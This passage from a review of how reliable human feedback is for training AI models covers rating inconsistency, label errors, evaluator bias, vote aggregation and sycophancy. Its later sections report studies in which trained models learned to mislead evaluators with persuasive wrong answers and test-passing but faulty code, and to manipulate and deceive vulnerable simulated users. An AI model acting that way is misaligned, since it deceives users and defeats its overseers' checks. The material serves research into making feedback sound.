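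*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searched two existing datasets for cases where the same person had rated nearly identical items. In one dataset, people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100, and their scores for two near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. In the other, people rated how harmful requests were, and 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points when two requests meant the same thing in different words. One person rated a request for help with disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

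Another evaluator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This example is one of 44 exact repeats that the researchers selected because the scores differed, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers think some such ratings express no preference, because a routine greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about. In the 1960s, political scientists similarly found that people who answered the same survey question months apart often gave unrelated answers.

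Wu tested whether people notice when someone switches their choice. After participants chose between two AI responses, a new page sometimes showed them the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They failed to report the switch in 91% of 200 trials. One participant had chosen an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the switch, they praised the other response, which says Lucifer is a planet, for being specific and accurate.

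This suggests that asking evaluators to explain their choices is a poor way to check them. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The page displayed only one response, so participants may have forgotten which unfamiliar text they had picked, and some gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

### Checking labels against a committee

A retest can show that an answer is stable, but not that it is right. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) looked for wrong labels in Anthropic-HH by comparing the dataset's labels with the scores of eight gold reward models, used as a stand-in for the reference. They chose these models from the best performers on RewardBench, a public test for reward models. For each pair of answers, they counted how many of the eight models scored the human evaluator's choice higher.

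| Models that agreed with the human label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

For about 26% of the labels, at most three of the eight models agreed with the label. All eight disagreed with the label for one pair of answers to a user who asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The human evaluator preferred the answer that suggested asking the dog over the one that suggested a large dog bed.

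The researchers then had three people judge 160 of the pairs again, with 40 from each row of the table. They could also say that both answers were good or both were bad, and they had to explain their decisions. From these explanations, the researchers identified six causes of unreliable labels:

| Cause | New majority reversed a label no model supported | Both answers were bad | The three people disagreed |
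|---|---|---|---|
| The original evaluator made a mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| The question was a matter of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| People used different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| People set different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both answers gave harmful advice | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both answers were false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Next they cleaned the dataset by reversing every label that no model supported and removing the harmlessness pairs with one to three supporting models. They trained one language model on the cleaned data and another on the original data, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared their answers to 100 prompts. It rated the model trained on cleaned data at least as good on 77% of them. That model also predicted 83% of the labels in its test data, compared with 72% for the other, but its test data had been cleaned too, which probably made the labels easier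 to predict.

The committee of eight reward models is not an independent check on human feedback, because the models were themselves trained on preference data. If they all learned to favor fluent answers, they would all reject the same correct label. Preference data can also contain large errors. Yeh and colleagues name UltraFeedback as a typical source for gold reward models, and Wu describes a scoring bug in it. Fixing the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. Wu does not say whether it affected any of these eight models.

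The comparison after cleaning has a similar weakness, since one AI system judged data that other AI systems had helped to clean. The human check is better evidence. When no model supported a label, the three people usually preferred the other answer too, which makes the 7% a more credible estimate of plain mistakes than the 26%. That estimate is still rough, because the check covered only 40 such pairs.

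### Confident answers and long ones

Evaluators who agree may all be responding to something they weren't asked to judge. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's apparent confidence has this effect. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, and carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves.

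| Style of answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but the crowdworkers reported the fewest in them, and their judgements put the three styles in exactly the wrong order. The researchers checked 300 answers across five styles, so each error rate rests on about 60 answers. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for error. Today's systems may make different mistakes.

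Earlier in the study, the crowdworkers had agreed fairly well about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa's, but that agreement did not reveal this bias.

An answer's overall quality also affected judgements about particular faults. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes included an answer to a different question. Evaluators correctly marked it as irrelevant but also tended to mark it as less factual, even though they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the question. When a separate group scored overall quality, refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Evaluators also gave longer answers higher scores, until the answers became repetitive. This may be partly reasonable, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

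A reward model may learn such tastes along with the intended ones. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to record 19 features of the answers in Anthropic-HH, such as whether they were harmless or eloquent. They estimated how many points each feature added to an open reward model's score, before and after training on the dataset. The scores span about 15 points.

| Feature | Points added before training | Points added after training |
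|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | +2.09 |
| Eloquence | +1.40 | +0.81 |

The feedback seems to have taught the model what its designers intended. It reduced the reward for eloquence but did not remove it. The reward model also favoured a positive tone. When the researchers had another AI system change the tone but not the meaning of a random 1% of the pairs, the reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive the answers sounded had a clear effect.

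Even before the rewriting, the reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. One reason may be that the choices were hard, since GPT-4 detected no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs. Where GPT-4 did detect a difference, its choices tended to conflict with the same labels as the reward model's scores did. Revel and colleagues take this as a sign of confusion in the data, though two AI systems could also share a bias.

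### Why do evaluators disagree?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to cope with a breakup. One answer is sympathetic and the other lists practical steps. Two evaluators might choose differently because one clicked the wrong button. They might want different things from a friend in this situation. Or they might both have been told to pick the more helpful answer, which one took to mean "more comforting" and the other "more informative". Each source of disagreement behaves differently:

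| Source | If the same person answers again | If the instructions become clearer | If more people answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | The answer often changes | Little changes | Errors tend to cancel out |
| Different values | The answer stays the same | The disagreement remains | The most common values win |
| Ambiguous instructions | The answer stays the same | The disagreement shrinks | The most common reading wins |

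Averaging evaluators' ratings reduces the effect of random slips, but not the effect of differences in evaluators' values or in how they interpret the instructions. If 70% of evaluators take "helpful" to mean "informative", the majority will favour the more informative answer, even if the developers wanted the answer to comfort the user.

In the study by Yeh and colleagues, mistakes accounted for only 2% of the cases where the three evaluators disagreed, while differences in taste, criteria and thresholds accounted for 94%. The researchers deliberately left "better" undefined, so some of these disagreements could be about the instructions rather than values.

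Ambiguity probably explains much of the disagreement in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where people rated how similar two AI responses were. Individuals gave stable ratings when they saw the same pair again much later. But on another statistic that corrects for chance, agreement between people was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. People have little reason to want two texts to be similar, so the disagreement more likely came from different ideas of what counts as the same meaning than from different preferences.

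Disagreement between groups can be harder to explain. Jha looked at 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs. Experts may value different things, but random mistakes could also produce this result. If all four people wanted the same thing and each independently made a mistake 20% of the time, about 11% of such pairs would have opposite winners. Asking the same people to judge the pairs again would help separate these explanations.

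Jha found that both groups ranked the six chatbots in the same order. Many of the differences therefore cancelled out over thousands of comparisons. He estimates an 86% chance that at least one chatbot would change places if there were ten in the same range of quality.

Even slips don't always cancel out. Someone who should rate a request's harm at 100, the top of the scale, can only err downwards. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the evaluators in their harm dataset gave ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent evaluators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The limits of the scale may explain part of the gap in ratings, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers did not test whether training without the less consistent evaluators' ratings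 would produce a better system.

### What happens when groups are pooled?

When evaluators want different things, a reward model trained without information about who made each judgment merges their preferences into one score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. It can be the evaluator's income, the day of the week, or the instructions. In Anthropic-HH, for example, some evaluators were instructed to prefer helpful answers and others to prefer harmless ones, but a reward model trained on the combined data isn't given the instruction behind each judgment.

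In their main example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from wealthy families. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose mentioning it makes an answer 1 point worse for each wealthy student, because of the extra text, and 20 points better for each poorer one. If 80% of users are wealthy, mentioning the grant improves the answer by an average of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points.

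80% of comparisons will favour leaving it out, so the Bradley–Terry formula will score leaving it out about 1.4 points higher than mentioning it. Nobody has made a mistake, but the comparisons don't record how much is at stake for each student.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the share of evaluators who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the option ranked first can lose to another in a direct vote.

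Suppose a chatbot can answer a medical question directly, answer with a warning, or refuse. Sixty percent of evaluators rank the direct answer first, the answer with a warning second, and the refusal third. The other 40% rank the answer with a warning first, the refusal second, and the direct answer third.

| Answer | Preferred to the direct answer | Preferred to the warning | Preferred to the refusal | Average |
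|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| With a warning | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The learned reward will rank the answer with a warning highest, although 60% of evaluators prefer the direct answer. This result depends on which answers the evaluators happened to see. If the developers had left out the refusal, the direct answer would have ranked highest. Some people might still think the result a fair compromise, since no evaluator ranks the answer with a warning last.

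Evaluators who understand the rule can also gain by lying. If the 60% pretend to prefer the refusal to the warning, the warning's average falls to 40%, the average for the refusal rises to 50%, and the direct answer wins with 60%. These evaluators would give the same answers on a retest and agree with each other every time.

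## What happens to feedback once a system is trained to win approval?

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that bats are blind and asks how they find food. The best answer would mention that bats can see. If evaluators tend to prefer answers that don't correct the user, training on their choices will make corrections rarer and approval higher. Approval rises because the system has learned to give the answers that evaluators were already wrongly preferring, not because their standards have changed.

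Training could also raise approval by changing the evaluators. A user who talks for months to a chatbot that never contradicts him might come to dislike corrections and give a low rating to an answer he would once have found useful. To tell the two effects apart, researchers could show the new answers to people who have never used the system. If the newcomers overrate them too, the mistake is a common one. If only long-time users do, the system has probably changed them or attracted people who already liked such answers.

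### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the story, had three minutes to decide whether the choice was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students, who could run it on their own tests, had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

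For the stories, the researchers used two learned rewards. One imitated earlier evaluators' judgements of similar arguments. The other was learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two chatbots. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. This imitated the students, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a trial.

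| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

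True accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

Approval also became weaker evidence that an answer was right. If half of all answers are right and evaluators approve 80% of the right ones, the first row's rise from 41% to 65% in wrong answers approved lowers the share of approved answers that are right from 66% to 55%.

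The trained story models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the student evaluators' tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the dataset's tests, but its clear layout made the error easy for evaluators to find.

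The evaluators were as careful with the trained model's answers as with the earlier ones. They didn't know which answers came from before training and which came from after, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy rose and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the models learned to mislead because of flaws in the reward.

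### Could the models have learned to be right?

A critique on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argues that the models in the story experiments usually lacked the information they needed to answer correctly. It reports that the training code cut off each story after a few hundred words. In the critique's check, GPT-4o judged that about 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

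Even a perfect reader could then be sure of only the other 12% and would have to guess the rest, scoring about 56% overall. The model started at around 52%, so it could gain almost nothing by reading more carefully. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

The critics repeated the experiment that used the general reward model. With the original set-up, they too saw the learned reward rise while true accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model that could read texts that long, and had it reason before answering. True accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model and instructions but hid the stories again, accuracy no longer fell but stayed close to chance, so access to the story seems to account for most of the improvement.

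According to the critique, Wen and colleagues consider the limited information realistic because human evaluators also judge without knowing everything. The critics answer that the paper doesn't mention this choice and that a company would treat it as a serious bug. But the critics did not repeat the human study, and they fixed only one of the three experiments. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, in which about a third of the task descriptions were cut short. The critics agree that training on human feedback gives a system an incentive to mislead.

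The original experiment is still evidence about what happens when a system cannot find the right answer and the learned reward cannot check it. In that case, training can only make the system more persuasive. When the critics made it possible for the system to find the right answer and for the reward to check it, training on the same kind of reward improved accuracy. Deployed systems probably face both kinds of question, and neither study shows how common each is.

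### Do people prefer to hear that they are right?

A chatbot that goes along with a user's false belief or bad plan is called sycophantic. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that this was common in the five assistants they tested. They also found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful it was (cited in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*). This led to the widely held view that human feedback teaches chatbots to flatter.

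However, agreeing with the user is often correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether people prefer answers that agree with them even when agreement is inappropriate. They had an AI grader score how far each answer in three datasets agreed with the user, and separately classify the user's claim as, for example, valid, invalid or contested. The grader's judgment of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority view of three researchers in 92% of 299 test answers.

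| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference between more and less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The preference for agreement was weak overall, and much of it was appropriate. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the preference was over 14 points in both Anthropic-HH and Chatbot Arena. When the user had made an invalid claim about morality or relationships, it was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 in Anthropic-HH and −2 in Community Alignment, a dataset with evaluators from five countries. So people sometimes reward agreement with invalid claims, but how much depends on who they are, what they see and what the researchers ask them to judge. The datasets differ in all three,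 so comparing them can't show which matters most.

Some sycophancy also appears before a model receives any feedback. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 versions of small open models at successive stages of training. They put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how much it changed the probabilities the model gave to the answers.

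The study measured probabilities because counting changed answers can be misleading. Suppose one model assigns a 90% probability to its own answer and 10% to the user's, while another assigns 60% and 40%. In log-odds, the first model favors its own answer by 2.2 and the second by 0.4. If the user's claim shifts each model by 1 toward the user's answer, only the second model changes its answer, although both gave the claim equal weight.

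Every base model, trained only to predict text, already shifted towards such claims, and it shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. But when the user objected after the model had answered, the base models mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did. If the objection named another answer, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones.

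The further training included imitating example answers as well as training on preferences, so human feedback may not be the only cause. Earlier studies also disagree about when in training sycophancy arises. As Yao and colleagues note, a 2022 study found that large base models already agreed with users' opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this.

### How can a weak preference have a strong effect?

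Shapira and colleagues work out when training on a learned reward makes agreement with false beliefs more common. In the ideal version of RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the original system, an answer's new probability is proportional to

(original probability) × exp(β × learned reward)

where β is the optimisation pressure. Suppose a chatbot originally agrees with the user who thinks bats are blind in 20% of its answers and corrects him in the rest. Every correction has a learned reward of 0. The table shows how often the chatbot agrees after training, for three possible rewards for agreement.

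| Pressure β | Agreement always scores 1 | Agreement always scores −1 | Agreement scores −1 in 99 cases out of 100 and 5 in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 13% | 15% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% | 32% |
| 2 | 65% | 3% | 98% |

In the last column, sycophancy falls with light training but becomes almost universal with heavier training, which selects the rare sycophantic answers that score very high. A developer who tested the system only after light training would think the problem was going away.

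The effect also depends on how sure the original system is. If it never agreed that bats were blind, training would have no agreeing answers to make more common.

The learned reward for agreement depends on how people choose between agreeing and correcting answers. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward depends on the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. For example, suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, because the mistake there is dangerous. The average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. The learned reward is then slightly higher for correction, although evaluators prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten.

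To test how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a user's false belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, sycophancy became more common as the researchers chose the highest-scoring answer from a larger set. On the other questions, which were the majority, it became less common.

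Training can therefore amplify a weak preference. In Anthropic-HH, when one answer was more agreeable than the other, people preferred it about 59% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a gap of 0.35 points. If agreement alone explained this gap, training with a β of 5 would raise the share of agreeable answers from 20% to about 60%. But answers also differ in many other ways, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that much of the agreement people prefer is deserved.

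Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose instructions stressed values such as empathy or supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played down the same values. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect. When values were picked at random, stressing them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

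Shapira and colleagues suspect that feedback favours agreement most when the person who asked the question also judges the answer. Someone who thinks bats are blind may mark down a correction because it looks wrong to him. They haven't tested this, but if they're right, there is reason to expect more sycophancy from training on users' own reactions than from training on other people's judgements.

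### Why did OpenAI withdraw an update to GPT-4o?

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use memory and more recent data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had found these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

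Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

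The trial with users was a weak check on this fault. It relied on thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so a version that had learned to win thumbs-up clicks would do well. The expert testers were more useful because they asked whether the model behaved as OpenAI wanted, not only whether they enjoyed the conversation.

The update reached all users on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to:

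- test for sycophancy before each release;
- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when users' reactions look good;
- give more weight to testers who spend time talking to the model;
- invite some users to try new versions early and comment on them.

A few days earlier, in a shorter account titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

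This case shows that a system can win real users' approval while behaving in ways its developer considers harmful. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report the effect of removing the thumbs-up reward alone. The account also comes from OpenAI itself, which did not publish the data behind it.

Memory may have contributed too. OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made it more sycophantic, but had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested something similar in 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. This happened without any further training, so better feedback during training might not be enough to prevent it.

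### What if only a few users can be manipulated?

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on the reactions of simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive these users when that won better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

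Suppose honest answers win approval 70% of the time from all users, but manipulation wins it every time from the vulnerable 2%. A system that manipulates only those users raises its overall approval from 70% to 70.6%. Training can reward this because it adjusts behaviour towards each kind of user separately. A developer who watched only the average would hardly notice the change, and a reviewer who read the conversations of 50 users chosen at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none from a vulnerable user.

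Simulated users let researchers run training that would be unethical on real people. The result shows that a system can find vulnerable users if they exist. It doesn't show how many real people are vulnerable or how they would react, because the simulation determines both. Wen and colleagues' paid evaluators were real people, but they had never encountered the system and spent only minutes on each answer. Neither experiment followed real people over time, which would be needed to find out whether a flattering assistant changes what they believe or want.

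### Whose values count if the system can change them?

*The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) describes a valet who could change the values he is supposed to serve. His employer, an ageing billionaire, wants to give his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas of what makes one good, so he asks the valet to educate him. The valet could focus on administrative costs, suffering animals or people close to home. Any of these would fit the billionaire's vague ideas, but each could lead him to a different charity and different values.

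Suppose the billionaire would currently rate a medical charity 6 points and an animal charity 4. If the valet describes both briefly, the billionaire's values stay the same and he donates to the medical charity. If the valet instead spends an evening telling him true and moving stories about animals, the billionaire would then rate the animal charity 10 and the medical charity 5, and he would donate to the animal charity.

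| What the valet does | Score by the billionaire's present values | Score by the values he ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Describes both charities briefly | 6 | 6 |
| Tells stories about animals | 4 | 10 |

A valet who wants the billionaire to be pleased afterwards will tell the stories. A system trained on users' final ratings would do the same, even if every rating were honest. A valet who goes by the billionaire's present values will keep the descriptions brief, but that rule would also stop the billionaire from learning anything that might change his mind, even though he asked to learn. His later judgement may be the better one if the stories told him something important about animals, but his earlier judgement may be better if they only exploited his sentimentality.

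Forbidding lies and threats is not enough, because the stories are true. Armstrong concludes that if a system could talk anyone into anything during a pleasant hour's conversation, no list of forbidden methods would be complete. We would have to judge the system by comparing what it led the person to do, believe and value with some ideal outcome. That comparison requires an account of the person's values, which the feedback was supposed to provide.

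In the discussion below the essay, Paul Christiano proposed a way to avoid this. If he asked his AI system what it was trying to achieve in a conversation, and it said it was trying to make him believe something, he could object and it would stop. A system that mostly tries to help would therefore let its user correct its remaining faults, and it would have to tell more and more lies to hide them. On this view, the system should answer to the user as he is now and influence his values only in ways he wants.

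Wei Dai, another participant, replied that the system might be completely honest and still lead its user astray. It might have a mistaken view of moral philosophy, offer to explain the best arguments on both sides, and present them so clearly that the user adopts the same mistake. No question he asked would have revealed a lie, and afterwards he would see nothing to correct. If the user's current views set the standard, it changes whenever the system changes his mind. If his original views set the standard, Dai saw nothing in the method that would correct the system after it had convinced him of something false.

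Christiano accepted that this was a problem but thought it less urgent than making systems try to help at all. He pointed out that people's values have always changed for reasons they didn't choose. Over the last few centuries, new kinds of jobs, compulsory schooling and weaker family ties may have changed those values more than AI will. Dai was more worried, partly because many people have little idea how they want their values to develop. If such a person asked a system to help them work out what to care about, the answer might depend mostly on the system's own tendencies.

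## Can feedback be made more reliable, or its errors corrected later?

Developers can try to improve feedback before a system trains on it, or to correct the system after it has learned something wrong. Using more evaluators helps with random mistakes, and weighting evaluators by expertise or modelling their beliefs can help when some of them know or see too little. To fix other errors, developers need to ask evaluators a different question or ask at a different time.

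### Asking after the consequences are known

Someone who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking for the rating after the outcome is known. Letting real people suffer bad outcomes for training would often be impractical or unethical, so a language model simulates the outcomes. The evaluator judges the conversation only after learning, for example, whether the television had the 8K resolution the shopper needed.

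Suppose no television in the shop has 8K. A shopper would give the chatbot 5 points after buying a television with 8K, 1 after buying one without it, and 3 if the chatbot honestly told her to buy nothing. If it falsely promised 8K, she might give it a 5 before opening the box, but she would give it a 1 afterwards. Even if the simulation wrongly reported 8K one time in ten, the false promise would average only 1.4 points, compared with 3 for the honest advice. The chatbot can't raise that average by praising the television, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what it told the shopper. It could still get higher ratings by steering people towards products that the simulation consistently overrates.

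Liang and colleagues trained small language models this way, using a larger model to simulate both the shopper and the evaluator. They then had 200 people online use either a chatbot trained on immediate ratings or one trained on ratings given after simulated outcomes.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
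| Satisfaction after learning it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The true benefit is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. As the first row shows, the problem is easy to miss because a company that looked only at immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good.

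The shopping training also affected other tasks. On a test of whether models make things up, training with simulated outcomes improved the score from 0.44 to 0.50, while training with immediate ratings lowered it to 0.43.

The researchers gave participants their requirements, and a glance at a product's specifications showed whether it met them. Career advice is harder to judge, because its results take years to appear and depend on many other things. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need more elaborate simulations. Hindsight also can't resolve cases where the system has changed what the person wants, as with the billionaire who heard moving stories about animals.

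### Asking for reasons as well as choices

A system can record an evaluator's choices correctly and still infer the wrong reason for them. Suppose evaluators always prefer clips in which a robot picks up the larger of two boxes, and the larger box is always red. A reward for picking up the larger box and a reward for picking up the red box would fit these choices equally well. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a short reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger".

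Their method represents each clip as an arrow φ in a space with many dimensions, and a language model turns the reason into another arrow, ψ, in the same space. The method then splits the clip's arrow into a part that lies along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Each part contributes to the clip's score, and training pushes the first part's contribution to predict the evaluator's choice. The stricter of two versions also pushes the second part's contribution to be the same for both clips. If colour ends up in the second part, it can no longer make the red box score higher.

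The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. The figures below are for picking up a cube, with reward models that took camera images as input.

| Training data | Pairs ranked correctly after the swap |
|---|---|
| Choices from this task only | 17% |
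| Choices from all four tasks | 53% |
| Choices and reasons, without splitting the arrow | 81% |
| Choices and reasons, with the stricter split | 96% |

The first reward model did worse than chance because it had learned to follow the colour. Comparisons from tasks with the opposite colours helped, and the reasons helped further. But in the pulling task, when the models received numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images, the stricter version ranked 86% of pairs correctly, compared with 91% without reasons.

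Evaluators might not have to explain every choice. In another test, accuracy was 78% when a quarter of the comparisons included reasons and 82% when all of them did.

However, a program produced all the choices and reasons, and in the cube tasks every reason was true. In Wu's experiment, by contrast, real participants readily justified choices they hadn't made. A false reason could be worse than none, because this method would push the system to attribute the choice to the wrong feature. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect.

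### Asking about what the evaluator neglected

Suppose an owner shows her robot how to carry coffee. She concentrates so hard on always keeping the mug well away from her laptop that she sometimes passes close to other people. The robot might infer that she doesn't mind how close the coffee gets to them. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) try to distinguish what a teacher doesn't care about from what she didn't attend to.

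Their robot sorts the features of a task into those the owner demonstrated well, those that matter but the owner neglected, and those that are irrelevant. It finds the neglected ones from variation in the demonstrations, and a language model helps it identify the irrelevant ones. The robot then keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about people, and assumes that an apple on the table doesn't matter. Finally, it asks the owner to compare pairs of movements, and it picks the pairs it expects to reduce its uncertainty most.

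Discarding the bad inference matters because it affects which questions seem worth asking. If the robot is already 99% sure which of two answers it will hear, the answer provides at most 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with up to 1 bit if both seem equally likely. A robot wrongly confident that the owner didn't mind hot coffee near people would see little point in asking her.

In simulations, this method earned 13% more on average than the standard one after five questions, and 11% more after ten. Merker and colleagues also tested it on 12 people, who answered ten questions for each of two tasks under each of four conditions. The corrected starting assumptions and telling people which feature to concentrate on each improved the learned reward, and together they improved it more than expected from their separate effects.

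The study tested only part of the method, because the researchers told the robot which feature the teacher had neglected. They also told participants what to want, so the study doesn't show whether the questions would help people work out their own priorities.

Telling people where to look has a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, results with such instructions peaked after a few questions and then declined. Answers about distance from people don't reveal how to weigh that distance against the laptop's safety. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot had named.

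### Helping the evaluator with critiques and debate

These questions don't help an evaluator who reads a whole program but misses its security hole. An AI critic might point to the faulty line, so she only has to check it. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker system decides which is right. Supporters hope a capable opponent can expose a false claim more easily than its author can defend it.

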